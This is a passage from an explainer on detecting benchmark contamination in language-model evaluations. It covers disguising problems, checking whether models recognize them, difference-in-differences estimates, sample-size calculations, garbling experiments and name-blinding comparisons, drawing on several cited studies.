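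This needs no disguise, so the agent can read the original description and column names. But the protection depends on the stated cutoffs, which cover only pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Five of the ten models came out in December 2025, so later stages of their training could have included newer material.

A new competition can also reuse an old problem. One of the four involves predicting which customers will leave a bank, a common exercise with many published solutions. The competition's date rules out solutions written for it, but not advice from earlier competitions. Such advice helped agents greatly in Jin and colleagues' experiment.

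The main drawback is that few competitions qualify. With four competitions instead of MLE-bench's 75, the standard error of an agent's average score would be about 4.3 times as large (√(75/4)) if results varied as much among the four as among the 75. Four tabular problems also don't test an agent's work with images or text.

The tests also go out of date quickly. Training data that runs to mid-2026 could include solutions to all four competitions, so a fair test of a model trained on it requires a new set. Scores from different sets are hard to compare, especially because Pinchuk rates each model relative to the best and worst in the group. To track progress over several years, an evaluator must either rerun old models on every new set or go back to competitions whose solutions are public.

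## How to test whether a disguise has worked

Evaluators often look for contamination by changing the questions and checking whether the score drops, as *Test of Time* (2025) describes. The score alone can't show whether a disguise has worked, because a drop and a steady score each have several possible explanations.

| Result | Possible explanation | Step that checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged score | The model still recognized the problem | 1 |
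| Unchanged score | The model had nothing useful to recall | 3 |
| Unchanged score | The test was too small to detect the change | 4 |
| Lower score | The disguise blocked recall | 3 |
| Lower score | The disguise made the problem harder | 2 and 3 |
| Lower score | Chance | 4 |

*Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025) gives another reason to distrust an unchanged score. What a model learns from one wording can carry over to another, so a contaminated model may score equally well on both.

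A lower score on disguised problems can have more than one cause, as a study of language puzzles shows. *LingOly-TOO* (Khouja, Yang and colleagues, 2025) took 82 problems from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, a school contest in which entrants work out the rules of an unfamiliar language from examples. It swapped the letters of each language according to handwritten rules that preserve the patterns a solver needs. The best models scored about 59% on the originals and at most 48% on the disguised versions. But disguising also lowered scores on problems from the 2025 contest that the organisers had not yet published, so the models can't have memorized them. The disguise also stopped the models from using what they knew about the languages, and it may have made the puzzles harder to read.

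### Step 1: check whether the model recognizes the problem

The evaluator shows the model the disguised problem and asks which dataset, competition or paper it comes from. This has to happen in a separate session from the test, because the question reveals that there is a source and may prompt the model to recall it. The evaluator should also ask about similar new problems. If the model attributes a new set of online comments to the Jigsaw challenge, its correct answer for the disguised Jigsaw data may also be a guess.

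The evaluator then searches the model's reasoning and logs from the test itself for the names of the source, its authors or its original files. If any appear, the disguise did not hide the problem's identity, but the model may not have used a published solution.

A test that finds no sign of recognition is only weak evidence that the disguise worked, because a model can recognize a problem without naming it, or recall a method but not its source. Angulo and colleagues point out that questioning a closed model cannot rule out exposure, so the accurate entry in a contamination report is often "unknown".

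A more sensitive check is to remove information that the solver needs. Khouja and colleagues deleted the examples from their puzzles, which made them impossible to solve by reasoning. GPT-4o still answered 8% of the original questions correctly, in some cases because it could translate the sentence into Welsh. It answered only 2% of the disguised ones correctly, so the disguise had mostly blocked this shortcut. Similarly, *Evidence Use and Identifier-Conditioned Prior Knowledge in Large Language Model Classification* (Windisch, Koechli and colleagues, 2026) found that a model could classify a cancer trial better than chance from the trial's identifier alone.

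For a disguised Kaggle competition, the evaluator could withhold the data and ask the model for the most promising approach. If the model proposes an unusual trick from the winning solution, it has probably recalled the trick.

### Step 2: check whether the disguise adds difficulty

The evaluator gives both the original and the disguised problem to a solver that cannot benefit from memory. A classical algorithm, such as logistic regression or a classical planner, needs the fewest resources, but it doesn't use the problem's wording, so this test misses difficulty caused by a confusing name or a missing explanation.

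Wording affects people who are new to the problem. Khouja and colleagues randomly assigned 172 people to an original or disguised puzzle, and those with a disguised one did 5.7% worse. The disguise therefore adds some difficulty of its own, though apparently less than the models' scores suggest. The trial used only six fairly easy puzzles, so the effect on harder ones could differ.

A heavier disguise doesn't necessarily make a problem harder. In *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension* (2026), people predicting the output of short programs were slower and less accurate when the code was disguised. The participants were 50 computer science students, according to *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026), which gives the same 20 tasks to language models. Heavier disguises did not always lower the students' accuracy further, and plausible but misleading names were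 especially likely to cause mistakes. An evaluator should therefore test the exact disguise that the models will receive.

A clean model is the best match because it processes the problem much as the tested model does. Sun and colleagues' fidelity score measures how closely a clean model's results on the two versions agree. However, clean models are rare for well-known problems. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) found none for most benchmarks. In one collection of 69 models, only a few old, weak ones were clean. The estimated effect of contamination on grade-school arithmetic questions was positive or negative depending on how the researchers weighted the results.

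### Step 3: compare known and new problems

If no suitable clean model exists, the evaluator can use the same model on problems it hasn't seen. This requires four average scores: K for known problems and N for new ones, each in original and disguised form. The difference-in-differences is

memory effect = (K original − K disguised) − (N original − N disguised)

Bordt and colleagues report that noise and reformatting lowered the models' scores by 6 points on memorized tables and by 0 on new ones, so the estimate is 6 − 0 = 6 points. If scores on the new tables had also fallen, by 4 points, the estimate would be only 2.

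The calculation assumes that, apart from blocking memory, the disguise is equally hard on both sets of problems. GPT-4's detailed results suggest that this assumption can fail:

| Format compared with the original | Loss on memorized tables | Loss on four new tables | Estimated memory effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded columns and slightly altered values | 6.4 | −1.3 | 7.7 |
| Anonymous columns and standardized values | 14.8 | 14.2 | 0.6 |

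The estimated effect almost disappears in the anonymous format, even though that format hides more and should block at least as much memory. This is probably because removing the column names hurt performance more on the new tables than on the memorized ones. Two of the memorized tables, Iris and Wine, are easy to classify from the numbers alone, and GPT-4 still scored at least 90% on both.

The estimate can also mislead when the model's original scores on the two sets are very different. Suppose a model solves 80% of the known problems and 20% of the new ones, and the disguise makes it fail a quarter of the problems it would have solved in each set. Its score falls by 20 points on the known problems and 5 points on the new ones, so the formula gives a memory effect of 15 points even if the model has memorized nothing. Comparing relative losses, which are 25% for both sets, avoids the mistake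 in this case.

The best protection is to choose at random which problems the model knows. An evaluator could take obscure competitions that an open model hasn't seen, train the model on solutions to a random half, and then test it on disguised versions of all of them. The evaluator should first confirm that training raised scores on the original versions of the trained half. Otherwise the model has nothing to recall, and a memory effect of zero isn't evidence that the disguise worked. *CleanScore* (2026) required such a check in a study of exam questions, and the study failed it. The estimated effect on the trained wording had to be at least +5 points but was −22.

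*CleanScore* also warns against selecting problems by their results. A model that newly solves a question in one wording is more likely to newly solve it in another, whether or not it trained on the question. After training on half the questions, the model newly solved 25 of them in the wording it had trained on, and its accuracy on fresh wordings of those 25 rose by 40 points. The same calculation on the untrained half gave a rise of 25 points, based on 12 questions, so selection may explain part of the 40-point rise that looks like memory carrying over to new wordings.

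### Step 4: run enough attempts

Suppose an evaluator wants to detect whether a disguise lowers GPT-4o's medal rate from 8.5% to 6.5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is no change, the number of attempts needed on each version is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

With p₁ = 0.085 and p₂ = 0.065, this gives 7.85 × (0.0778 + 0.0608) / 0.0004, or about 2,720 attempts on each version. That is 37 passes through the 75 competitions in MLE-bench, compared with the ten passes Chan and colleagues made with their rewritten descriptions. At 1,800 GPU-hours per pass, testing both versions would take about 133,000 GPU-hours.

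The formula is correct only if attempts are independent and all have the same chance of a medal. Attempts at the same competition don't meet these conditions, because some competitions are much easier for the agent than others. In Chan and colleagues' main experiment, GPT-4o won a medal in 8.7% of single attempts. If every attempt had that chance, six attempts at a competition would produce at least one medal 42% of the time, but the actual figure was 17%.

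These figures would fit, for example, a 50% chance of a medal in 17% of the competitions and no chance in the rest. The results of repeated passes would then vary less than the formula assumes, because most competitions would never yield a medal. Coding tasks can be even more predictable. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a small coding agent attempted each of 128 tasks eight times. It never solved 83 of them and always solved 10, and the variation within tasks was 34% of what the formula assumes.

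| Assumption about repeated attempts | Attempts per version | Passes through MLE-bench |
|---|---|---|
| Every attempt has the same chance | 2,720 | 37 |
| A 50% chance in 17% of competitions, none elsewhere | 1,620 | 22 |
| 34% of the assumed variation | 920 | 13 |

The smaller numbers are enough only for a conclusion about these 75 competitions. A claim about competitions in general also has to allow for the choice of competitions, and more attempts at the same ones don't reduce that uncertainty. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, therefore advises against pooling repeated answers to one question as if they were separate questions. The formula he gives for the number of questions is

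n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ₁²/k₁ + σ₂²/k₂) / δ²

Here δ is the average change to detect, and ω² is the variance of the true change across competitions. The σ² terms are the variances between attempts at the same competition on each version, and k₁ and k₂ are the numbers of attempts. More attempts shrink the contribution of the σ² terms towards zero but don't reduce ω².

Memory might well help a lot in a few competitions and not at all in the others. If a disguise lowers the chance of a medal by 50 points in 4% of competitions and has no effect in the rest, the average loss is 2 points and its variance across competitions, ω², is 50² × 0.04 − 2² = 96. Even with unlimited attempts at each competition, the evaluator would need about 190 competitions to detect the loss reliably. Several rewordings of one competition don't count as separate competitions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting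 Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) accounts for this by resampling whole questions, together with all their paraphrases, when it estimates the error.

Larger sets of tasks need fewer runs. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents 60,000 times on a set of 500 software issues. Scores from identical runs of the same agent differed by up to 6 points. Scores still varied when they set the models to always choose the most probable token, which in theory removes the randomness. They estimate that it typically takes nine runs per agent to detect a 2-point difference and 36 to detect a 1-point difference.

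Step 3 needs more attempts than a simple comparison because its estimate combines the errors of four averages. If there are as many new problems as known ones, and they are equally variable, each average needs twice as many attempts as it would in a simple comparison.

### Garbling a problem until people can't read it

Sendyka and colleagues instead damaged each problem gradually and measured how quickly the score fell. They used programming and maths problems, not machine learning tasks. They took 40 problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises, and 20 from MATH, a popular set of maths questions released in 2021. Half of the LeetCode problems were old, and half were from March 2025, after all five of the tested models had come out.

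Each problem was damaged in three ways: by adding typing errors, deleting random words or cutting off the end. Each method had ten levels of severity, up to 1.0. A program counted as correct if it passed two or three test cases, and a maths answer had to match the published one.

| Measure | Old LeetCode | New LeetCode | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of success at level 0.3 | 5% | 49% | – |
| Level at which success halved | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
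| Level at which success reached zero | 1.0 | 0.70 | 1.0 |

Above level 0.7, the models solved new LeetCode problems in none of 900 attempts and old ones in 122 of 900. Four researchers with strong coding and maths skills looked at random examples and judged that they couldn't understand any LeetCode problem above level 0.5. They did not try to solve the problems, so this is only a rough human baseline. All five models solved one problem from the fragment "Given a signed 32-bit integ", which omits the task of reversing the integer's digits.

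Decoy problems gave more direct evidence of recall. A well-known LeetCode problem asks for the median of two sorted arrays (lists of numbers) combined. Sendyka and colleagues wrote a similar-looking problem that asked for the median of each array separately and did not say the arrays were sorted. All five models solved the LeetCode problem instead, even though the decoy was readable.

The old LeetCode problems were also easier. The models solved about 61% of them when undamaged, compared with 33% of the new ones, and an easier problem may remain solvable after more damage. That could explain some of the gap between the two curves, but not how the models solved fragments that omit the question.

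Sendyka and colleagues prefer to summarize the curve by the level of damage at which success halves. This would be a poor test for contamination, because the models had probably trained on MATH, yet their success halved at a lower level of damage on MATH than on the new LeetCode problems. The researchers suggest that damage affects MATH problems more because they are four to six times shorter. Success on unreadable text is a better sign of recall, provided the answer is hard to guess.

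Garbling reverses the expected effect. Bordt and colleagues' disguise hid cues to a problem's source but kept the information needed to solve it, so performance dropped more on known problems. Garbling destroys that information but can leave enough cues for recall, so performance drops less on known problems. An evaluator who applies the difference-in-differences formula to garbled problems should therefore expect memory to make the result negative.

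An evaluator could test a disguise by garbling both the original and the disguised description. If a model can solve the garbled original but not the garbled disguise, the disguise has probably removed the cues the model needed to recognize the problem. Garbling can't serve as the disguise itself, because it makes the problem unsolvable for a model that doesn't recognize it.

### Comparing answers instead of scores

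Some tasks have no agreed right answer, so a drop in the score can't reveal the influence of memory. Cuccarese (2026), in *Epistemic Blinding*, compares the model's answers with and without names. The procedure has six steps:

1. Find the columns that contain names the model may know, such as genes or companies.
2. Replace each name with a code, using the same code wherever the name appears.
3. Look for other values that could reveal a name, and rescale, group or remove them.
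4. Shuffle the rows.
5. Give the coded and named versions to the same model in separate new sessions.
6. Translate the codes back and compare the answers.

Cuccarese applied this to drug research. For each of four cancers, Claude received seven numbers about each of 100 genes and ranked the 20 most promising drug targets, both with the genes' names and with codes in their place. On average, 84% of the genes on the coded list were also on the named list, so about three of the 20 changed. Well-known genes tended to rank higher when Claude saw their names; in one brain cancer, PTEN went from 15th to 3rd.

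The explanations also changed. In colorectal cancer, the gene KRAS rose from 5th to 1st when it was named, and Claude cited existing drugs that act on it, which weren't in the table. However, the coded version may not have hidden KRAS. Cuccarese warns that a mutation rate of 42% is enough to identify the gene in this cancer, and Claude cited a rate of 42.1% in its explanation for the coded gene.

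Both lists included every gene that approved drugs already target. This is weak evidence that the codes did no harm, because there were only 11 such cases across the four cancers and Claude found them all with or without the codes.

In a second experiment, a model chose the 20 best-value companies from about 500 large US firms. Over five repeats with different random seeds, the lists it made from coded names and from real names shared 13 companies on average. Seeing the real names doesn't necessarily improve such judgments. An earlier study also hid company names. *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis* (2023) distinguishes knowledge of what happened next, which helps a model's predictions, from general knowledge of a company, which can distract the model from the news. Cuccarese doesn't claim that the coded answers are better.

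The main weakness is that Cuccarese does not report how much the lists differ between two runs of the same version. The cancer experiment ran each version once. If two runs with coded genes also shared only 17 of their 20 choices, the names would have had almost no measurable effect on which genes made the list. The repeated company experiment is more convincing because some companies moved in the same direction in most repeats, but it also lacks this baseline.

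With that baseline, the comparison could also work for machine learning agents, and it might detect changes that don't show up in medals. In the Jigsaw challenge, an evaluator could give some runs the original description and others the disguised one, then count how many in each group try translating the comments. The evaluator would then compare the difference between the groups with the difference between two batches of runs on the original.
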